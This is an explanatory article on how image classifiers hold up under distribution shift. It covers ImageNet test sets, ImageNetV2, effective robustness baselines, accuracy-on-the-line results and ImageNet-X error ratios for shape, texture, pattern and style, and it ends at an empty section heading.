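# How vision models hold up when shape, texture, pattern and style change: what benchmark studies show

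## What is distribution shift, and which visual changes are tested?

In image recognition, distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it later has to classify, while the set of classes stays the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call such shifts the norm in real use, giving the examples of a hospital that buys a new scanner and a carmaker that takes a lane-detection system from one city to another. Classifiers usually lose accuracy when the images change, and how much they lose depends on what has changed.

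An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a number for every class on a fixed list. The network first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then divides exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all the classes, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is its confidence. Because the numbers must add up to 1, a plain classifier cannot answer "none of these".

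Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ResNet-50, a widely used network, on a photograph of a cat. It assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". When they replaced the cat's fur with elephant skin, the network assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including all the cats. A person would still see a cat in the altered picture. One picture proves little about networks in general, but it shows that changing a single property of an image can completely change a network's answer.

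### ImageNet and its test set

Those class names come from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of this research. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version in common use, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. They gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object its label named. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so researchers normally test on the validation set (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of validation images on which its top answer matches the label. This measure is a little rough because each picture has only one official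 label, yet Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation pictures show objects from more than one ImageNet class. A "wrong" answer therefore sometimes names something that is really in the picture.

The larger limitation is that Russakovsky and colleagues collected the validation images by the same strategy as the training images, so standard accuracy estimates how often a classifier is right on pictures of the kind it learned from. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write this as the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the classifier and the image x and label y come from the training distribution D. That probability may differ for another distribution. Suppose that nearly every cat in the collection has its fur in sharp focus. Fur alone then identifies the cats in both the training and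 validation sets, and a classifier that relies only on fur would score as well as one that has learned the whole animal. To tell the two apart, a tester needs images in which the fur is missing or wrong.

Even the validation set differs slightly from the training set, so the ordinary test already involves a small degree of distribution shift. Its images date from up to three years later, and Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

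### The model families

Every model that the benchmark studies compare combines an architecture, which is how the network processes an image, with a separately chosen training method, which is how it learns.

A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, each detecting a local feature such as an edge, and later layers combine these into larger features. AlexNet made the design famous in 2012, ResNet-50 is the usual reference model, and ConvNeXt is a modern version. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and every layer combines information from all the patches, however far apart they are. Convolutional networks may favour surface detail over overall form because they start from small neighbourhoods, but experiments are needed to test this.

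Either architecture can learn from labelled images, which is called supervised training, or from unlabelled images, which is called self-supervised training. SimCLR and DINO, for instance, are self-supervised methods that train a network to produce similar internal descriptions of two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph. The network doesn't learn class names this way, so researchers usually add some training on labelled images before they test it as a classifier.

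*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learns from images and their accompanying texts. OpenAI trained it on WIT, a private collection of 400 million image-text pairs. The model has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. It then adjusts both networks so that matching pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so.

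To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user feeds the class names or descriptions to the text network and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because the model can recognise a class, such as cats, without first being trained on labelled examples of it. The 400 million web images used to train CLIP still include many cats.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on the data of a particular task, complicates comparisons between models. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares a vision transformer with a ConvNeXt, each in a supervised and a CLIP version. The supervised versions were trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000-class set. The CLIP versions were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection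 of captioned web images, and were not fine-tuned. If a supervised transformer and a CLIP transformer behave differently, the cause could be the images, the captions or the fine-tuning. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the amount or quality of the training data. The categories "CLIP" and "convolutional network" also overlap, because the image network inside a CLIP model can be convolutional.

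### Shape, texture, pattern and style

Pictures of a cat can illustrate how shape, texture, pattern and style differ. Shape is the form of the object, and it is nearly all that remains in an outline drawing without fur, colour or shading. Texture is the fine, repeating quality of a surface, so a cat with elephant skin keeps its shape but has another animal's texture. Pattern means markings. A cat with a leopard's rosettes has the shape and fur of any other cat, but unusual markings. Style applies to the whole picture. In an oil painting, the cat may have ordinary proportions and markings, but the brushstrokes are visible in the background as well as on the cat.

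Researchers do not keep to these meanings. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, and texture as any image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. A picture packed with bottles therefore counts as a texture. In *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues asked people to mark how photographs differ from typical images of their class, with separate labels for texture and pattern. Their example of an unusual texture is a sheared sheep, and their example of an unusual pattern is a striped object. A cat with odd stripes would be a pattern case in *ImageNet-X*, but a texture case under Geirhos and colleagues' definition if the stripes repeat evenly enough.

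The sheared sheep also differs from the elephant-skinned cat in that its surface, though unusual for a sheep, does not suggest any other class. The cat is a cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. A classifier might recognize sheared sheep well and still label the cat an elephant, so a result about "texture" from one kind of test cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

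The meaning of "style" varies just as much. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give a sketch as their example of a change in style, whereas Geirhos and colleagues use edge drawings to test how well a network recognizes objects by their shape. The elephant-skinned cat was made with a technique called style transfer, which took its "style" from a photograph of elephant skin, so the word there means roughly what "texture" means elsewhere.

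Pattern raises a problem specific to ImageNet, because changing a cat's markings may also change its correct label. Kisel and colleagues point out that "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are separate classes whose dictionary definitions differ only in the coat, which is mottled in one and striped in the other. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this problem by merging ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday ones, such as cat, elephant and bottle, so "tiger cat" counts as a correct answer for a tabby.

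### Four kinds of test set

Tests of these changes differ most in where their images come from.

| Kind of test | Test set | What the images are |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated photographs | ImageNet-X | ImageNet's own validation photographs, with human labels for sixteen visual factors |
| Newly collected photographs | ImageNetV2 | Photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure |
| | ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes |
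| | ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| Altered photographs | ImageNet-C | Validation photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage |
| | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs with the surface look of randomly chosen paintings |
| Rendered or generated images | PUG-ImageNet | Computer-rendered scenes with one factor varied at a time |

Annotated photographs involve no distribution shift, strictly speaking, because they are the ordinary ImageNet validation set. Researchers measure accuracy separately for photographs with a given label, such as unusual texture. This shows which kinds of picture are associated with mistakes, but only for variation that ImageNet already contains.

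Newly collected photographs come closest to real use, but the camera, light, background and angle all change together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which changes caused it. Scores also depend on how the images were chosen. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a poor score for ResNet-50 is guaranteed. Class lists also differ between test sets. Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, so Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compute standard accuracy on the matching classes before comparing. Their measure, effective robustness, is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts.

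When researchers alter a photograph, they have the original and know exactly what changed. ImageNet-C, the standard set of altered photographs, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Such alterations are popular partly because they are easy to apply to any picture, but simulated fog differs from real fog. Rendered images give even more control. Researchers can turn the object, relight it or give it a new surface without changing the rest of the scene, but the pictures may not look quite like photographs.

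Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Experiments are needed to show whether success on synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Two widely used test sets are hard to classify in this way. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Both are natural by Taori and colleagues' definition because no experimenter altered the images, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues do not count them as natural images in their own survey of test sets.

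A test set is shifted only in relation to a particular training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this point about ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. ImageNet-C's blurred and badly compressed pictures were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Web collections such as LAION contain many such pictures, so much of ImageNet-C is no longer a shift for models trained on those collections. The replacement benchmark they propose uses six deliberately strange distortions, including a mosaic of small pictures and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, on the reasoning that such images are rare even on the web.

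### Two senses of "out of distribution"

Researchers call images unlike the training images "out of distribution", or OOD. The term covers two situations that require opposite responses from a model. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained on sunny scenes. The system should still label a car in the snow "car", because the class is known and only the conditions have changed. But if a deer appears and the system has no class for deer, it should decline to pick any of its classes.

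Specialists call the snow case covariate shift and the deer case semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the labels are new. Studies of accuracy under shift deal with cases like the snow. Recognising the deer as unfamiliar is unknown-class detection, which most papers call OOD detection.

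The shared vocabulary causes confusion. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is on the list of classes. Robustness researchers call the same photograph out of distribution if the training set had no blurry images. *LAION-C* and a critique of detection methods by Li and colleagues, presented at the same machine-learning conference in 2025, both have "out-of-distribution" in their titles. *LAION-C* tests whether models still name known objects correctly, while the critique is mainly about detecting images that don't belong to any known class.

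Being good at one does not make a classifier good at the other. The critique's example is a network that has learned only cats and dogs and is then shown an airplane. Softmax must divide the whole probability between "cat" and "dog". If the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may give a wrong answer with high confidence, however well it classifies blurry dogs. The line between the two cases can also be unclear. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. Going by the labels, the cat is an unknown class. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is only an unusual example of a class it already has.

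## How can robustness be told apart from accuracy?

A classifier that scores well on shifted images may just be more accurate in general. To tell whether it handles the shift itself unusually well, researchers need to know what accuracy on shifted images to expect from a model with its accuracy on standard images. They can often predict this, according to evidence from a test set that was meant to have no shift.

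### The ImageNetV2 replication

By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning and comparing models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether the models had become good at those images and little else, a problem called adaptive overfitting. They repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from Flickr with roughly the same upload dates as the originals. They mixed these with some of the original validation images and showed them in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers clicked the images that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who clicked it is its selection frequency. For every class, the team then drew ten new photographs to match the originals'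 distribution of selection frequencies, for a total of 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new set, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error cannot explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point.

Adaptive overfitting is also unlikely to explain the drop. The order of the models barely changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, in percentage points. Since the slope is above 1, better models lost slightly less. If people had been fitting their models to the validation images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. This test would not detect overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, as Recht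 and colleagues concede, but they attribute most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" shows that the choice of images affects measured accuracy, even when they come from the same pool and their labels have been checked by hand. On one new test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. The drop shrank to 3.2 points on a set limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected as showing the class. On a set of the ten most-selected photographs in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

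Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching step itself made the new set harder, because a selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy estimate. They compared the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads each time, the two piles will have the same record, but about half of the fair coins' next flips will be tails. Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins, because nobody has filtered them and many are poor examples of their class. A high selection frequency is therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet picture with the same frequency.

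In a simplified model of the process, the "matched" set mixes images that follow ImageNet's true distribution of selection frequencies with images that follow the unfiltered Flickr distribution. The first group's share is n/(n + α + β). Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the shape of the Flickr distribution. With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the matched set would be no better than unfiltered candidates.

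Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the first measurements had put the new set slightly ahead. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Other corrections leave more unexplained, with 5.7 points remaining after simple reweighting by the new measurements and 4.6 after the jackknife, a standard bias correction.

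A newer explanation for the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 is that more of its images have several valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, against 16% of the original validation images. Across the 315 models tested, accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. The drop was 0 to 6 points under a stricter score, which requires all the valid labels and gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels.

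That contrast is probably overstated. The extra labels for the two sets come from different annotation projects, and an earlier sample of 1,000 images from each gave 34.4% and 30.0%. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels per image, lenient scoring would raise models' accuracy more on that set. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely due to single-label scoring, but they find that some of it remains among images with the same number of labels.

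The size of the drop on ImageNetV2 is still disputed. The linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2 is better supported, since Recht and colleagues found a good linear fit on all three of their variants, including the one on which accuracy rose. Choosing different images moves the line up or down, but models still fall along it.

### Effective and relative robustness

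Taori and colleagues turned the line into a measuring tool. They ran 204 ready-trained ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, where a condition might be ObjectNet or one type of blur at one severity. They describe 78 of the models as standard, meaning that someone trained them on the usual ImageNet training set with no special aim of robustness. Another 86 had some robustness treatment, such as unusual image alterations during training or a modified architecture. A further 30 had learned from far more data, in one case a billion Instagram pictures. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.)

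For each shift, the method starts with a plot of the standard models, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical one. Both axes use the logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which turns 50% into 0, 90% into about 2.2 and 99% into about 4.6. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in plain percentages must eventually fail. Recht and colleagues' line, for example, predicts a negative score for any model with a standard accuracy below about 18%. A regression on the transformed values gives a slope w and an intercept b. Converting back to percentages gives the baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x:

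logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below that baseline, where acc1 is standard accuracy and acc2 is shifted accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The example has no baseline, so the table below uses the ImageNetV2 line from Recht and colleagues, in plain percentages for simplicity.

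| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Baseline: 1.11 × standard accuracy − 20.2 | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Effective robustness ρ | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

Model B gets more of the shifted images right, so it is the better choice if only that score matters. But an ordinary model with B's 90% standard accuracy would be expected to reach 79.7% on those images. Relative to their standard accuracy, B performs poorly under the shift and A performs well.

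A high ρ is no use if the model got there by becoming worse at everything. Suppose that a robustness treatment turns an ordinary model with 80% standard and 68.6% shifted accuracy into one with 70% and 62%. The baseline at 70% is 57.5%, so the treated model has an effective robustness of +4.5 points, even though it now gets fewer shifted images right than before. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, which compares the treated model f′ with the untreated model f it came from:

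τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f)

In this example τ is −6.6 points. A worthwhile treatment needs both numbers to be positive.

Adversarial training trains a network on images with tiny changes calculated to fool it. On a test that scores a model by its worst answer across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, meaning that on average they did better than their standard accuracy predicted. But τ averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 versions, meaning that on average they did worse than the untreated networks.

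### What the 204 models showed

The baseline fitted the standard models closely. Its r² (the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for) was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.83 on a set of video frames with poorly matching categories. Newer architectures had higher shifted accuracy, but only by about as much as their standard accuracy predicted.

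Most robustness treatments also left models near the line on these newly collected photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even they gained little on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, several networks trained on the Instagram pictures had 1.5, and a very large network trained on 300 million Google images had 1.1. More data alone did not guarantee a gain, since another network trained on the same Google collection had a ρ of −0.23.

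The size of the gain depends heavily on the shift. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the best model trained on more data reached a ρ of 29.1 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 with a positive τ of 5.7. The finding that more data adds a point or two therefore applies to ImageNetV2, whose photographs differ very little from ImageNet's.

Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones, and found a weak and uneven link. On ImageNetV2, models' effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with their robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with their robustness to adversarial attacks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On ObjectNet the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26. The correlations for corruptions were higher on the two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Robustness to some single corruptions,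 such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with robustness to natural shifts than the average over all corruptions did. Yet models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial robustness to newly collected photographs, which suggests that the correlation had some other cause.

ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, doesn't fit the pattern. The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against standard accuracy bends sharply at the ResNet-50's standard accuracy. Weaker models score near 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among the 200 classes. Above the bend, each extra point of standard accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to the way the photographs were selected, and fit separate lines on either side of it. Later models improved quickly on ImageNet-A, whereas on ImageNetV2 and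 ObjectNet the initial drop in accuracy was smaller but shrank slowly. A steep rise on ImageNet-A may therefore show only that a model no longer makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50, a 2015-era network.

### Why a line should appear at all

Nothing in the definition of accuracy requires scores on two test sets to line up. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which they would. Give every image a difficulty t and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

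Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a straight-line function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with a different μ and σ. Two quantities that are each linear in s are linear in each other, so the classifiers fall on a line, and a harder test set lowers the line without bending it. (Probit and logit have nearly the same shape, and researchers use either.)

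The model's key assumption is that one number captures a classifier's skill on both sets. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation. Still, it suggests looking for exceptions among shifts where accuracy depends on a different skill from the one the ordinary test measures.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether accuracy on familiar kinds of images and accuracy on shifted ones follow a straight line. It covered several kinds of image and more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. The line held surprisingly widely. On a replication of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, r² was 0.997, and on satellite images from later years it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1%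 of the training images moved it along the same line.

Three of their cases behaved differently:

- **Tumour detection.** Camelyon17 contains patches of breast cancer tissue, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training set, with its own staining and scanning. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.
- **Gaussian noise.** When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, r² fell to 0.44. With noise that varied across neighbouring pixels in the way the photographs themselves do, it was 0.93.
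- **Wildlife cameras.** On photographs from new camera locations, networks trained from scratch followed a loose trend (r² of 0.536). Networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different and tighter one (0.881).

Miller and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. In their model, each of two classes is a round normal cloud of points, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, probit-scaled shifted accuracy is close to a fixed multiple of probit-scaled standard accuracy, and the approximation error shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result no longer holds if the noise changes the shape of the clouds, which fits the noise experiment. It can also fail if the classifier was trained on other data that contains information about the shift. Such a classifier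 can sit above the line, as some of the models trained on more data did.

### When the relation reverses

On Camelyon17, standard accuracy is of little use for predicting performance at a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher standard accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. Suppose, for example, that cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, and the shifted photographs swap the backgrounds. A model that relies more on the background will then do better on the ordinary test and worse on the shifted one.

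They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer from ten random starts for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher standard accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. But the differences in standard accuracy were small, and the trend became obvious only when they added a training method designed to produce classifiers that rely on different features. With ordinary training methods, they also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

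Earlier surveys could easily have missed these downward trends. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. The finding is compatible with the linear trend on ImageNetV2, where models differ by some 60 points of standard accuracy and the shift is mild. It applies to choosing among similar models under a harsher shift, where the usual practice of keeping the version with the best standard accuracy may discard the best one for the new conditions.

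Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with many nuisance features that have no bearing on the class, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower bound on the error that such noise and features cause on shifted data.

### Models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on the test set used to measure standard accuracy. The ImageNet validation set is the natural choice for models trained on ImageNet. It is a less obvious choice for a CLIP model trained on captioned web images, because ImageNet differs somewhat from that training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of test set can reverse which models appear more robust.

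One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a public set of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. A second reference set was then built from YFCC images, each labelled by matching its caption to ImageNet class names. When accuracy on that set replaced ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both plots, the models that looked more robust were the ones trained on data from a different source than the reference set. They scored low on that set, so the baseline predicted low accuracy on the shifted test, and their actual accuracy was higher than predicted.

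The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once, with x as accuracy on one and y as accuracy on the other:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. The table gives mean effective robustness, in percentage points, over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The mean excludes ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

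| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Part of the shrinkage is expected, because the plane has one more adjustable number than the line, that number separates the two groups of models, and the groups in the table were used to fit it. Ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION are a fairer test because they were not used in the fitting. Their mean effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. Most of their apparent advantage was therefore predictable from accuracy on the two kinds of ordinary image.

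The advantage is still real for someone choosing a model, since the LAION models got more sketches and renditions right at equal ImageNet accuracy. But under the two-reference baseline, the results no longer suggest that CLIP training makes a model more resistant to shifts beyond what it gains from a different collection of images. The method also needs a test set that matches each model's training data. OpenAI trained its original CLIP models on a private collection, so outsiders cannot apply the method to them directly.

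### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Controlling for standard accuracy is now a familiar practice, but many studies still don't do it. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts CLIP models while they are in use, reports accuracy gains over the strongest rival method of 0.8 points on ImageNet-A, 0.7 on ImageNetV2, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains alone don't show whether the method copes better with the shift or improves accuracy in general. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that increases changes such as cartoon style step by step, attributes part of the greater robustness of larger models to their higher standard accuracy. It also reports that VMamba, a newer type of architecture, did better under its shifts than transformers and convolutional networks with comparable ImageNet scores, so standard accuracy doesn't explain that difference.

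Researchers have also become more careful about how they measure the fit. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares the ranking of 3,000 transformer designs on ordinary images with their ranking under each type of corruption separately, so that a strong relation under one type is not assumed to hold under another. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests ways of predicting shifted accuracy, warns that a few outliers can produce a high r² without a real linear relation, and that r² is just as high when the relation is reversed. It prefers rank correlation, which is negative when the relation is reversed. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) extends the idea to language models, removing the effect of ordinary performance before testing whether models that do well on one shifted test also do well on another.

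The term "effective robustness" is not always defined the same way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. By that definition, models A and B from the earlier example score 0.94 and 0.84, which ranks them in the same order as before. But two ordinary models on the assumed baseline, with 80% and 90% standard accuracy, would score 0.86 and 0.89, although ρ is zero for both. A model can therefore still score higher just by being more accurate in general. The same paper also compares models at equal standard accuracy, which avoids this problem without a fitted line.

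## Which kinds of variation cause the most mistakes?

Shifted test sets such as ObjectNet change many visual factors at once. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues built ImageNet-X to examine the factors separately and find which are most common among models' mistakes.

### Sixteen factors and three typical images

People find it hard to say what is unusual about a photograph on its own, so the annotators saw each one beside three typical images of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. They ticked any of sixteen factors that set the new image apart, then wrote a short description and an even shorter summary. For a cow standing in the sea, the ticked factors include pose, background and small size, the description is "cow in water at the beach" and the summary is "beach, far-away". Trained annotators labelled all 50,000 validation images this way, plus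 12,000 randomly chosen training images.

The factors also cover colour, lighting, other objects in the picture and several ways of hiding part of the main one. "Subcategory" marks a distinct type or breed within a class, such as a minivan among cars. Shape, texture, pattern and style have one-line definitions in Appendix A.2 of the paper:

| Factor | Definition | Validation images with a tick | Validation images with this as top factor |
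|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | "The object has different pattern – e.g., striped object." | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Shape | "The object has different shape." | 1,889 | 675 |
| Texture | "The object has different texture – e.g., a sheep that's sheared." | 878 | 283 |
| Style | "The overall image style is different – e.g., a sketch." | 574 | 44 |

Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation images and background for 71%, because two photographs of the same kind of thing rarely match in either. To pick out the main difference, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave each image a single top factor. They used software to convert the annotator's comment and the names of the ticked factors into vectors, then chose the factor closest in meaning to the comment. Pose (15,031 images) and background (14,743) were still the most common. The top-factor counts total 46,027, so about 4,000 images are missing from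 them.

### The error ratio

The main results use top factors and a measure called the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − factor accuracy) / (1 − standard accuracy)

By Bayes' rule, this equals the factor's share of the model's mistakes divided by its share of all images. A ratio of 2 means the factor is twice as common among the mistakes as among all images, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

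One vision transformer in the study has a standard accuracy of 84%, so it gets 16% of images wrong. Its error ratio for texture is about 2.1, which gives an error rate of 0.16 × 2.1, or about 34%, on texture images (about 95 mistakes in 283 images). The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), here 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 39% for the error rate, and from about 1.8 to 2.4 for the ratio. Texture images are clearly harder than average for this model. It is unclear whether they are harder than images with a partly hidden object or an unusual subcategory, since the model's ratios for all three lie between 2.02 and 2.11. Testing more models doesn't narrow the interval, because they are all tested on the same 283 photographs.

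The 44 style images are too few to show much about style. If they were as hard as the average image, the transformer would get about seven of them wrong, but chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7. Four extra mistakes would raise it from 1.0 to 1.6. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the analysis using every factor ticked for an image instead of only the top one. This raised the number of style images to 574, and style was then one of the easier factors.

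A newer set of annotations points the other way. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and marked "renditions", meaning objects that appear as a toy, drawing, sculpture or other representation. Of the images with a single valid label, 410 are renditions. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, misclassified 21.0% of these renditions and 11.2% of all single-label images, a ratio of 1.9. For EVA-02, a vision transformer and the most accurate model they tested, the ratio was 1.5. With 410 images, sampling error is unlikely to explain either result. However, renditions only partly overlap with images in an unusual style, since an ordinary photograph of a toy also counts as a rendition.

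### What the models got wrong

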